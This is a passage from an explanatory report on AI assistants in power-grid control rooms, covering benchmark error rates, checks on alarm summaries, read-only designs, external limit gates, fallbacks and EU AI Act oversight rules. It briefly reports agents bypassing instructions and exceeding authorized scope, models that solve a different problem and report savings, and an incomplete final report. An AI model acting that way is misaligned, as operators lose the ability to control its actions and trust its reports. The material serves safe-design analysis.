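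PNNL's partnership with Amazon Web Services is at an earlier stage. The trade site AZoM reports that the laboratory will use the simulated control room where it also trains operators to test AI tools in scenarios involving severe weather, rising demand and attacks. The plans include neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned pattern recognition with explicit knowledge, in this case about how electricity behaves. Possible uses include deciding where to shut off power during a wildfire.

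PNNL has described how an assistant could check its own advice. In the design that Khuhro summarizes, an agent looks for overloads, identifies possible remedies and reruns contingency analysis with the recommended action. Khuhro also reports PNNL's findings that language models invent types of data and sometimes write in the wrong query language. PNNL also warns that outdated data can lead to invalid answers.

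### Errors that remain when the software calculates correctly

Kibaek Kim, one of GridMind's developers, says in Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* that all numerical results come from tested tools and are verified before the user sees them. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an unrelated system that checks, after an answer is generated, that its figures match the tools' output. These are sensible protections against fabrication, but an answer can still be wrong even if every number in it came from a tool, because the assistant may calculate the wrong case, misread the result or leave out something important.

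Verification can also miss a bad calculation or a reporting error. In a GridMind demonstration, load on the test grid was 4,242 MW but generation was only 3,868.4 MW, a gap of 373.6 MW. Generation should slightly exceed load, because lines lose some power. Jin and colleagues give a tolerance of 0.0001 per unit for such mismatches, which is 0.01 MW on the 100 MVA scale usual for this grid. The system still rated the solution's quality 7.2 out of 10. Its written answer pointed out the gap and recommended checking it, but also called the convergence "good".

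It is harder to notice when a model has analyzed the wrong case. Konjicija and Peleš (2026), in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, gave four language models the same three tasks on a synthetic 200-bus grid. One task was to reduce generation costs by adjusting the output of power stations, although costs were already at their minimum. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported no improvement. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead changed which power stations were running and reported savings of 36.9 and 34.9 percent. The savings were real in the simulation, but the two models had solved a different problem from the one they were given, and their plans used up spare generation that an operator might want to keep.

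In another task, the models had to find the most critical single-line failures. All four correctly identified the failure that would raise costs by 21.6 percent. However, two other failures left no feasible way to operate the grid, and an engineer would have ranked the possible blackout above an increase in costs. Three models found one of these two failures, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found neither. Konjicija and Peleš think that the models prioritized cost because the instructions mentioned it before infeasibility, and that they did not search far enough down the list of heavily loaded lines.

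At least one language model may have misread the results in GridMind's contingency test. Jin and colleagues asked six models for the five most critical lines on the 118-bus grid. Five gave the same list and a maximum overload of 137 percent, while GPT-5 Mini listed one different line and gave 165 percent. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer and attribute the disagreement to differences between the language models. Either 165 percent is correct and the other five models missed the worst overload, or GPT-5 Mini misread its results or ran a different calculation. The grid has only 186 lines and transformers, so conventional software could simulate the loss of each one and show which figure is correct.

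### Published error rates

The table below shows results published in 2026 on power system tasks. They are hard to compare because the tasks and scoring differ.

| Task | Language model | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find two infeasible line failures, 200-bus grid | GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One search per model | Each found 1 of 2 |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One search | Found 0 of 2 |
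| Find the 20 worst double failures, 39-bus grid | GPT-5.5 | 8 versions of the grid, 1,035 pairs each | Found 30% |
| Same | Qwen3.5 | Same | Found 8% |
| Answer questions about equipment data | GPT-5.6 Sol | 300 questions | 74.2% fully correct |
| Same | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Same | 46.5% fully correct |

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on double failures. Each model had to choose up to 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs to test. GPT-5.5 found about 6 of the 20 worst pairs on average, though its results varied widely between versions of the grid. A simple rule, which was to test the most heavily loaded lines first, found about 10, while random selection found fewer than 2. For this task, a grid company would do better to let the simple rule choose the cases and use the language model to explain the results. On such a small grid, a computer could also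 test every pair.

Another model, Command-R, tested 13 percent of the worst pairs but reported only 2 percent, because it submitted a final report for just one of the eight grids. An operator who saw only the report could not tell that the assistant had already found some of the missing failures.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, generated two years of measurements and 24,939 documents for 761 synthetic devices, then asked nine models to diagnose faults, apply operating rules and compare devices. Each model had 5 minutes and 50 tool calls per question, and an answer counted only if every part was correct. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85 percent on diagnosis and 88.9 percent on applying rules, but 48.7 percent on comparing devices, even though 74 percent of its individual entries in the comparisons were correct. Many of its wrong comparisons must therefore have been partly correct,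 which makes their errors easier to overlook.

Better retrieval would solve only some of these problems. On the diagnosis questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro retrieved 95.7 percent of the necessary evidence but answered only half the questions correctly. On the comparison questions, Kimi-K3 retrieved 67.9 percent of the evidence but answered 2.7 percent correctly. A complete list of sources is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

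Cloud computing offers a closer parallel to alarm summaries. *AlertGuardian* (2026) reports that a system using a DeepSeek model correctly identified the root cause of an incident in 90.5 percent of cases with retrieval and 82.5 percent without it. Neither figure measures how often the summaries omitted an important alert.

These results show that an assistant's accuracy on one task is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another, so a grid company would have to test an assistant on the company's own alarms and procedures. The results do not give an error rate for Genie or SEA-IT. The tests use synthetic grids or data, most involve few cases, and newer models may do better.

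### Why omissions are hard to find

An operator can check a statement in a summary by looking up the alarm it describes. If the summary omits an alarm, the operator has nothing to look up, and automation bias makes them less likely to search for missing alarms.

Suppose 25 of 1,000 alarms are important. An assistant mentions 20 of them and omits five. The operator checks 50 of the 1,000 original alarms at random. The sample contains none of the five omitted alarms if all five are among the 950 that the operator did not check:

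P(none) = (950/1000) × (949/999) × (948/998) × (947/997) × (946/996) ≈ 0.773

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.773 = 0.227

The operator therefore has about a 23 percent chance of checking at least one of the five, and still has to recognize that it matters. To raise this chance to 95 percent, the operator would have to check 450 alarms, which would take about 38 minutes at 5 seconds each.

A rule that always displays critical alarms works much better. It might cover the loss of any high-voltage line or large power station, any breach of an emergency limit, and the loss of measurements from any substation. The table below assumes the rule selects 60 of the 1,000 alarms.

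| Check | Reading time | Chance of including at least one | Chance of including all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 alarms at random | 4 min | 23% | Almost zero |
| 450 alarms at random | 38 min | 95% | 2% |
| Rule that covers all five | 5 min | 100% | 100% |
| Rule that covers four of the five | 5 min | 100% | 0% |

The rule selects only the kinds of alarm that someone anticipated would matter. Low voltage may be unimportant at one substation but the start of a collapse at three neighboring ones, and a language model might connect these alarms when a fixed rule does not. The rule can also select too many alarms, since a severe storm could produce hundreds of critical ones. If the alarm program has stalled, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003, no alarms appear, so the screen should also show when the last alarm arrived.

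Software can make the rule more useful by comparing the critical alarms with those the summary cites. If the rule selects 60 alarms and the summary cites 56 of them, the display can list the other four, so the operator has four alarms to read instead of 60. This requires the assistant to attach each alarm's identification number to the statement that covers it.

Even with omissions, the summary may be a large improvement. In 25 minutes, an operator could read 300 of the 1,000 alarms. If the alarms came in random order, those 300 would include an average of 7.5 of the 25 important ones, whereas the assistant reported 20. Real operators do better than random reading because they sort alarms by priority and voltage, but they may still see fewer of the important ones than the assistant reports. The five omissions are a reason to add the rule-based display, but not necessarily to give up the summary.

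At the panel OATI convened, someone asked how to test whether a model misses critical events. According to Khuhro, the panelists recommended comparing it with conventional methods, testing each use separately, and keeping people involved as a second line of defense. The first two would reveal omissions, but the third works only if people can see information the assistant did not select.

### Checks on a summary

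Links to sources are the easiest check to add. GridMind stores each tool's output so that every number in an answer should have a record behind it, and Genie's answers about procedures include citations. An operator can follow a link to detect an invented or misread figure, because the source record is independent of the language model's answer. But the assistant selects which records to link, so this check can't reveal an alarm or procedure that the assistant left out.

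Raw data beside the summary can reveal omissions, provided the display gets the data directly from SCADA and not through the assistant's filters. The operator can then check the assistant's first answer independently, though this does not protect against a faulty instrument or an interrupted connection. With 1,000 alarms on the screen, the operator will also need the critical-alarm rule or another conventional filter to use the raw data.

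*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses deterministic recalculation to score AI on 41 families of tasks. Conventional software, which always gives the same result for the same inputs, recalculates the engineering quantities and checks the limits. It ignores the model's written explanation, so persuasive wording cannot raise the score of a physically impossible answer.

In a control room, the value of recalculation depends on who chooses the case. Software that repeats the assistant's own case can find an arithmetic error, but it would also have confirmed the savings that GLM-5.1 found for the wrong problem. RTE's server can export a study as a script, so an engineer can inspect the assumptions and rerun the calculation. A contingency analysis of the grid company's own list of failures is more independent, because the assistant has no influence over which failures are tested. It still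 relies on the same grid model and state estimate, so it would repeat any errors in them.

A second language model is a less independent check than it seems, because it can miss the same alarms as the first. Suppose each model misses a certain kind of alarm 10 percent of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss it 1 percent of the time. But if the second model also misses 60 percent of the alarms that the first one misses, both miss 6 percent. In the test by Konjicija and Peleš, models from four developers all missed the same infeasible failure. Disagreement between models is still a reason to investigate. The second model can find omissions only if it receives the original alarms, not just the first model's summary.

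| Check | Errors it can reveal | Independence from the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source links | Fabricated or misread statements | Partial: the assistant selects the sources |
| Raw data from SCADA | Omissions and misreadings | Yes, if it bypasses the assistant |
| Recalculation of the assistant's case | Calculation errors | Partial: same case and grid model |
| Contingency analysis of the company's own list | Also missed failures and wrong choices of case | Yes, apart from the shared grid model and data |
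| Second language model | Some errors of every kind | Partial: models can make the same mistakes |

An operator in an alarm flood has no time to do all these checks by hand. Software can compare the summary with the critical alarms and run the contingency analysis in the time it normally takes. The operator can then read any alarms the summary missed and follow the source links for the few statements that would change the next action.

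## Read-only access and bounded control in the guidance of nine security agencies

An AI system that only writes summaries can mislead an operator, but it can't open a breaker. Whether it stays in that role depends on how the grid company connects it to the equipment, which is a main subject of *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this guidance on December 3, 2025, with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as SCADA systems and power station controllers.

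The guidance is voluntary and covers all critical infrastructure, so it sets no numerical limits for power grids. The agencies want companies to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need. In their fictional example, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It decides beforehand that success means 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, with few false alarms. A grid company that writes down such targets before buying a tool can later judge whether the tool is worth its risks.

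### Passive and active AI

The agencies distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which influences control directly. A company can put passive AI's recommendations through the process it already uses to approve changes. Typically, one engineer describes the change, another reviews it, and they agree on how to undo it before anyone touches the equipment. The agencies urge caution with active AI because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

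If an active AI misreads the frequency and lowers generation by 10 MW every 10 seconds, and an operator takes 5 minutes to find the cause, the grid will be 300 MW short by then. A passive AI with the same fault would only recommend lowering generation, and output would not change until someone followed the recommendation.

CISA and its partners advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, but they do not rule it out. Where AI updates control logic, they suggest requiring a person to step in at points set by safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the equipment's state. A company could, for instance, require the AI in the example above to stop and call an operator whenever a second frequency sensor's reading differs from the first by more than 0.02 Hz. In its own summary, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) asks for a human in the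 loop in "critical decisions", which leaves each company to work out which decisions are critical.

The same model can be passive in one control room and active in another. A demand forecast is passive if an operator reads it and then orders a power station to start. If software feeds it straight into dispatch, the forecast is active, and an error changes power station output without anyone's approval. A grid company therefore has to classify the whole chain from the model to the equipment.

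An existing change process also helps only when there is time to use it, as with a new relay setting or tomorrow's switching plan. When a line will overheat in 15 minutes, there may be no second engineer or review meeting, leaving the operator as the only check on a passive AI.

### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies' firmest position is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can fabricate plausible but false information. "Safety" here means protecting people and property from the equipment.

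Some grid decisions clearly fall under this guidance. Before a crew repairs a line, someone has to establish that it is dead and will stay dead, and a language model should not make that judgment. An AI-written alarm summary is harder to classify. The AI makes no decision, but an operator may base one on the summary, and the agencies also warn that false information can lead to unsafe operating conditions.

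The advice is sound even for language models that make few mistakes. Safety decisions often have an exact criterion, such as whether a breaker is open and locked, and conventional equipment can test it the same way every time. A language model would add a source of error without adding much information. Language models are more useful for tasks without an exact criterion, such as finding past events that resemble the current one.

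According to the agencies, companies typically run predictive models close to the equipment, for example to detect anomalies in SCADA data, and language models on business networks, potentially with data exported from the OT network. The review-only design is based on this separation.

### Building a review-only agent

A review-only agent needs a technical barrier between itself and the grid. An instruction in its prompt not to change anything is not enough, since the agent could misread or ignore it. CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the OT network and give the AI no persistent access into it. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and several of the same agencies, adds detail on the connections. A design that follows both could work like this:

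1. A server inside the control network copies measurements to a buffer in a separate network segment, known as a demilitarized zone. The server starts every connection itself, so the control network needs no opening for incoming ones.
2. The AI reads the copy. It has its own login, distinct from that of any person or other machine, and that login allows only reading.
3. The AI's recommendation appears on a separate display, and software outside the AI's control logs the time, the inputs and the output.
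4. An operator who agrees with the recommendation enters the command in SCADA under their own login.

Even when connections are started from the inside, traffic can flow both ways, because replies can travel back over an open connection. The agencies recommend one-way transfer for data that goes on to business networks. A data diode enforces this physically, for example with a transmitter on one side of an optical fiber and only a receiver on the other.

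The separate login matters most after something has gone wrong. If the AI worked under an operator's account, the log could not show whether the AI or the operator had requested a file or issued a command. With separate logins and a record of inputs, investigators can also tell whether a bad recommendation came from bad measurements or from the model. The log is useful in normal operation too. If it shows that operators accepted 299 of 300 recommendations, half of them within 6 seconds, the company has reason to doubt that operators are checking the recommendations.

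This design prevents the AI from operating equipment, even if it makes an error or an intruder takes it over. It also keeps an AI crash from stopping SCADA. But an operator can still follow bad advice, such as a recommendation to open the wrong breaker, and customers would lose power just as they would if the AI had opened it. Read-only access also does not meet the conditions for meaningful review, because it gives the operator no extra time, evidence or training.

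If the copying stops, the AI may keep analyzing old measurements while SCADA shows new ones, which is another reason to display the age of the AI's data.

An "accept" button that sends the AI's recommended command to SCADA saves the operator some typing, but it requires a path from the AI's display back into the control network. The system then has a human in the loop, and its safety depends on the software waiting for the operator's click. This can be a reasonable choice if typing errors are a bigger risk, but the company should no longer describe the tool as read-only.

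### Limits outside the model

Some tasks involve too many small decisions for an operator to approve each one. For example, a controller that adjusts the voltage on a single local line every 15 minutes issues up to 96 commands a day. A power company can leave such a task to conventional automation or let an AI do it within set limits.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six agencies published in May 2026, recommends lists of permitted tools, constraints that agents cannot override, and permissions that expire. The agencies also recommend that agents be unable to change their own privileges or write to the logs, and that an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person. They warn against checking permissions only at startup, because an agent can then act on an approval that no longer applies. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*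 (2025) states the most important rule as "validators before actuators", which means that a check has to come before any equipment moves.

A language model reads a limit in its instructions as more text, and the six agencies note that agents may bypass such instructions to reach their objectives. AI developers disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had exceeded their authorized scope, which is another reason to enforce limits outside the model.

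The May guidance is stricter than the December guidance in one respect, since it advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Controlling the voltage of a public grid would hardly count as low-risk, so a grid company that follows both documents would not give that task to a language model. It could still consider a small neural network that only controls voltage, because the May guidance is mainly about agents built on language models.

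### A voltage controller with limits

In this illustrative example, a neural network controls a battery at the end of a long 20-kV line that serves villages and several solar parks. The battery's inverter can supply or absorb reactive power, which raises or lowers the local voltage. Engineers often express voltage as a fraction of its normal value, and *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) uses a permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05. The effect of a change in reactive power is approximately

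voltage change = X × ΔQ / V²

where X is the reactance of the line in ohms, ΔQ is the change in Mvar and V is the normal voltage in kV. With X = 8 ohms, absorbing another 0.5 Mvar lowers the voltage by 8 × 0.5 / 20² = 0.01.

A separate device, the gate, receives every command from the neural network. Only the gate has a login for the inverter.

| Component | Setting in the example |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Change the battery's reactive power; nothing else |
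| Size | At most 0.5 Mvar per command, and never more than 2 Mvar in total |
| Rate | One command every 15 minutes |
| Independent check | A power-flow calculation must predict 0.96 to 1.04 along the whole line, from data less than 30 seconds old |
| Expiry | Permission ends after 4 hours unless an operator renews it |
| Fallback | The inverter follows a fixed voltage rule |

The table below shows the gate's response in three situations.

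| | Accepted | Blocked | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Sunny morning, voltage 1.04 | Evening peak, voltage 0.965 | Midday, readings from the end of the line have stopped |
| Command | Absorb 0.5 Mvar more | Absorb 0.5 Mvar more | Any |
| Check | Predicts 1.03 | Predicts 0.955 | Newest reading is over 30 seconds old |
| Outcome | The inverter carries it out | Nothing changes; the operator sees the reason | The inverter switches to its fixed rule; the operator gets an alarm |

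The blocked command is within the size and rate limits. The neural network might issue it because it learned from summer data, when the sun keeps the voltage high at that hour. Only the power-flow calculation shows that the command would push a low voltage lower. Blocking it prevents harm but leaves the voltage at 0.965, so an operator may want to have the battery supply reactive power instead.

Suppose the voltage would be 1.06 without the battery, and the neural network has been holding it at 1.03 by absorbing 1.5 Mvar. In the fallback case, the inverter follows a fixed rule and absorbs 0.5 Mvar for every 0.01 by which the voltage exceeds 1.02. It measures the voltage at its own terminals, so it does not need the missing readings. The voltage settles at 1.04, where the inverter absorbs 1.0 Mvar and lowers the voltage by 0.02. This is slightly worse than under the AI but still within the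 permitted range.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A gate that checks commands one at a time can approve a dangerous series of them. On another morning, rising solar output gradually raises the voltage. Every 15 minutes it reaches 1.04 per unit, and the neural network lowers it to 1.03.

| Time | Battery absorbs | Voltage after the command | Voltage if the battery disconnects |
|---|---|---|---|
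| 10:00 | 0.5 Mvar | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 10:15 | 1.0 Mvar | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 10:30 | 1.5 Mvar | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 10:45 | 2.0 Mvar | 1.03 | 1.07 |

All four commands pass every check, and an operator watching the voltage sees nothing unusual. By 10:45, however, the battery can absorb no more, and if it disconnects, the voltage jumps to 1.07. The six agencies warn about this kind of development in general terms. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want controls that keep an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones on its own.

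A cumulative limit would help. If the gate allows a total change of 1.0 Mvar per hour, it stops the third command at 10:30 and alerts an operator. The voltage is then 1.04 and will reach 1.05 at about 10:45, so the operator has around 15 minutes to reduce the output of a solar park.

The gate could also calculate what would happen if the battery disconnected, as contingency analysis does for larger equipment, and should use the result to alert the operator early. It should not block the third command on that basis alone, because without the battery the voltage would be 1.06 whether or not the gate had allowed the command, and blocking it would only raise the voltage now.

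Gates that check each battery separately can also miss a combined effect. Two control rooms can miss one in the same way when they both move power to the same line. If four batteries near the end of the line each absorb another 0.5 Mvar in the same minute, each gate predicts a voltage drop of 0.01, but the voltage falls by about 0.04. The limits therefore have to cover all four batteries jointly.

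### Checking actions with a power-flow calculation

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) tested a more ambitious system that also checks actions before accepting them. A language model receives a description of the grid and a list of its violations, such as overloaded lines or voltages outside their limits. It writes a plan that can open or close switches, place and run batteries, or disconnect some load, preferably in that order. Other software applies the plan to a copy of the grid and recalculates the power flow. If the plan doesn't improve matters, the software undoes it and the language model tries again.

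| Test system | Problems to solve |
|---|---|
| IEEE 30-bus transmission grid | Two voltage violations and three overloads; a simpler case with overloads only |
| CIGRE medium-voltage distribution grid | 14 violations at once; a fault that isolates 5 buses |
| IEEE 69-bus distribution grid | 18 violations; 29 violations; a fault that isolates 13 buses |

Four of the six language models tested solved every scenario. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 63 percent and GPT-4.1 nano 44 percent. GPT-4.1 nano almost never disconnected load, which may explain many of its failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the fastest, averaging under 6 seconds, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 16. The better models removed nearly three violations per action.

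Even a weaker language model that fails more than half the time can be fairly safe in this design, because the power-flow calculation rejects its bad plans. Its errors still cause delays and leave problems unsolved.

The results are still far from enough to justify use on a real grid. The tests covered only seven scenarios on small grids. Zhang and colleagues call the work exploratory and have yet to compare it with conventional optimization, which might find better plans. Some of the actions are also unrealistic in real time, such as installing a battery at a new location in 6 seconds. The workflow has no step for an operator to approve the plan, so a grid company would have to add one or set firm limits on what the system may do.

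The check is also only as accurate as its grid model. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate for four kinds of command on a 14-bus test grid: changing generation, opening a line, disconnecting load and doing nothing. When a command would break any limits, the gate blocks it, lists those limits and refers the case to a person. In 1,000 trials, it blocked all 461 unsafe commands. This mainly shows that the program works as written, because the same grid model determined which commands counted as unsafe.

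Rafy therefore ran a second test with errors in the model. With errors of up to 20 percent in the load measurements, the gate let through 5.6 percent of the unsafe commands. When the lines' real limits were 20 percent lower than the model assumed, it let through about 30 percent. Keeping equipment ratings up to date may therefore improve safety more than using a more capable AI. The gate also uses the DC approximation, which ignores voltage differences, so it could not protect the line in the battery example. Because it tests one command at a time against a single snapshot of the grid, it would not detect a harmful series of commands.

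### Fallback

A fallback has to work when the AI, its data or its communications have failed. CISA and its partners recommend mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and thresholds that determine when to do so. They also want companies to negotiate the contractual right to switch off AI features in a vendor's equipment.

The simplest trigger is a missing or invalid answer. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) uses one in a system that reconnects customers after an outage. Its language models may choose only from a prepared set of actions. If the model that selects the plan gives no usable answer, conventional software takes the plan with the highest score:

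score = λ1 × weighted load restored + λ2 × critical loads restored − λ3 × voltage violations − λ4 × overloads

where the λ values are weights. Suppose they are 1, 10, 100 and 100. Plan A restores 8 MW of weighted load and two hospitals but causes one voltage violation, so it scores 8 + 20 − 100 = −72. Plan B restores 6 MW and one hospital without a violation and scores 16, so the software selects B. Either way, the chosen action must pass a full power-flow calculation before execution.

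This trigger does not detect a poor answer that is valid in form. The power-flow calculation would catch a plan that overloads a line, but not one that needlessly leaves a hospital without power. The company could score the AI's plan and the fallback's plan the same way and call an operator when the AI's score is much lower.

A more demanding trigger is a change to conditions for which engineers have not tested the AI. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) cites the automotive safety standard ISO 21448, under which designers define the conditions a system can handle and make it fall back safely when it leaves them. For the voltage controller, these conditions might include the range of demand in its training data and the normal arrangement of switches. If a crew temporarily connects the line to a different substation, the gate should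 end the AI's permission even though all its measurements are fresh.

The first fallback should usually be automatic. If one server runs the AI for 40 lines and fails during a storm, no operator can take over all 40 by hand at once. Fixed rules in the inverters can keep most of the lines within limits while operators deal with the few that need attention. Those rules also need maintenance, because a setting that suited a line three years ago may be wrong after two more solar parks have connected.

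### The costs of limits

In 95 percent of cases, Rafy's gate finished its calculation in less than half a millisecond, although a full calculation for a large grid would take longer. Waiting for a person to approve a command takes much longer. If a company requires approval for every command, the voltage problem may have grown or gone away by the time the operator responds.

False blocks are harder to avoid. Suppose a controller issues 1,000 commands, of which 20 are unsafe, and the gate blocks 95 percent of the unsafe ones and 5 percent of the safe ones. It stops 19 unsafe commands and 49 safe ones, so 72 percent of the blocks are false. At 4 minutes each, an operator would spend about 4.5 hours reviewing all 68. Operators who see mostly false blocks may also start to override the gate without reviewing the commands.

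Wider safety margins have the same effect. A gate that treats every line's limit as 20 percent lower is protected against ratings that are too high by that amount. But it may also restrict a line that can carry 100 MW to 80 MW, and the company may have to pay power stations to change their output even though the line had room. Engineers can reduce this cost by checking the actual ratings and keeping wide margins only where they remain uncertain.

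Operators need practice to take over manually from the AI. CISA and its partners share Bainbridge's concern about lost skills and suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors. The NCSC and its partners ask whether a company has a clear and tested procedure for manual intervention. If the AI is unavailable for 10 hours a year and six operators share the desk, each gets less than two hours of practice a year, probably during a disturbance. If the company instead switches the AI off for one planned 12-hour shift a month, each operator gets 24 hours of practice a year, and the company gives up the AI's benefit for 144 hours, or 1.6 percent of the year. That loss is modest if the company chooses calm days, but operators would still have to practice for storms in a simulator.

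## What the EU AI Act, NERC and New York require

The security agencies' guidance is only advice. There are also binding rules, but each regulates something different. The EU's AI Act covers the design and use of certain AI systems. NERC's standards cover North American grid companies and their operators, whatever tools they use. A New York order requires utilities to report which AI they have.

One example can test all three sets of requirements. A control-room AI recommends remedial actions for overloaded lines. In three months, an operator approves all 250 of its recommendations, most within 5 seconds each, although properly checking one takes about 4 minutes. All 250 happen to be sound, so nothing goes wrong.

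### When the AI Act treats a grid tool as high-risk

The AI Act's human oversight requirements apply to a control-room tool only if it is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating electricity supply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) interpret the Act's classification rules.

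According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), an AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act's critical infrastructure category only if it is intended as a safety component, it is used to manage and operate the electricity supply, and the company using it is a "critical entity" under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one grid company but not at another. A company does not have to tell a vendor that it is a critical entity, but it can require high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

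The Commission interprets a safety component as one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would lead to injury or property damage. It may detect dangerous situations or urgent maintenance needs, prevent or limit harm, reduce its consequences, or supervise another system that does one of these things. The definition excludes tools that only inform, organize or optimize. It would probably cover a neural network that sheds load in an emergency, like PNNL's HADREC.

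Tools that only recommend are harder to place. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples for electricity, and most tools of this kind are not high-risk:

| Example | High-risk? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | The functions are critical |
| Detects anomalies for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the operator's information |
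| Warns the control center of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several and does not act |
| Forecasts demand to optimize the grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm |

The first two examples describe nearly the same tool. Neither changes the grid, so the difference cannot be whether the tool acts or only recommends. The reference to critical functions might separate them, but operators often check anomalies because grid stability may be at risk. TenneT's GridOptions has features of both examples, since it optimizes switching and leaves the decision to a person but also supports decisions about how power spreads over the lines.

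In the outage example, the Commission reasons that a false warning does not create an outage. A missed warning can be more dangerous, particularly if operators have learned to assume that no alarm means no problem, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003. A false warning can also cause harm if the operator responds by switching load onto a line that cannot carry it.

The reasoning is also partly circular. The draft excludes some tools because an operator checks their output, but excluding them removes the requirements that would help the operator check it properly. If the tool in the 250-approvals example is not high-risk, the Act's oversight requirements do not apply to it.

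A system can still be high-risk if a person must approve its output, because the Act's article on human oversight refers to high-risk systems that provide recommendations for people to decide on. To avoid the high-risk category, a company would have to show that its tool has no direct protective function. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only narrow, supporting tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because directly protecting a grid is more than a supporting task.

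### A later date and unfinished guidance

The high-risk requirements for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date to December 2, 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems that public authorities use, however, must comply by August 2, 2030. This deadline would cover state-owned grid companies such as TenneT if they count as public authorities.

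This exemption gives private grid companies a reason not to improve their tools. A company that installs a tool in November 2027 can avoid the requirements as long as it leaves the design largely unchanged, but redesigning the tool later to show operators more evidence might bring it under the Act.

The Commission published the draft guidelines on May 19, 2026, more than three months after its deadline. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until July 23 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

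The final guidelines will not be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects national authorities to use them as a starting point, so a company that classifies its tool differently should keep a written record of its reasons.

The draft covers classification only. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that guidance on complying with the requirements will follow. European standards bodies are also preparing harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

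### Article 14, clause by clause

The Act's main provision on human oversight, *Article 14* (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk), applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, here the grid company, to carry out. A grid company that develops a tool for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

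Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable the people overseeing it to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under point (a), they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. For example, if the provider of the overload tool states that it tested the tool with no more than two lines out of service, the operator needs to see when a third line goes out. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, describes a typical failure in which the system monitors for anomalies but does not show them where the operator makes the decision.

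Point (b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, especially when it provides information or recommendations for human decisions. An on-screen notice that the advice may be wrong would arguably satisfy this, although the experimental evidence suggests that instructions cannot fully prevent the bias. The unofficial guide recommends showing the system's confidence and adding extra steps before consequential actions.

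Point (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. If the overload tool shows 110 percent loading, the operator needs to know whether this is the present or the N-1 loading, because an N-1 overload may leave time to compare several remedies.

Point (d) covers the power to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. The guide warns against overrides that require escalation, such as a call to a manager. The clause does not require a prepared alternative, and an operator without one may be unable to reject the advice in time. Reversal is also limited, because an operator can reconnect customers after unnecessary load shedding but cannot undo the outage.

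Point (e) requires that overseers can intervene or stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state. Switching equipment off is not always safe on a grid. If an AI-controlled battery is holding down the voltage on a local line, for example, the stop button should stop the AI, return the inverter to its fixed rule and leave the battery connected. A tool that only recommends actions is easier to stop, but operators then have to find remedies themselves.

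None of the five points mentions time, or evidence independent of the AI. An authority could still interpret the requirement that oversight be effective and suit the context of use to include both. Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement and border control, but the Act has no comparable rule for opening a transmission line.

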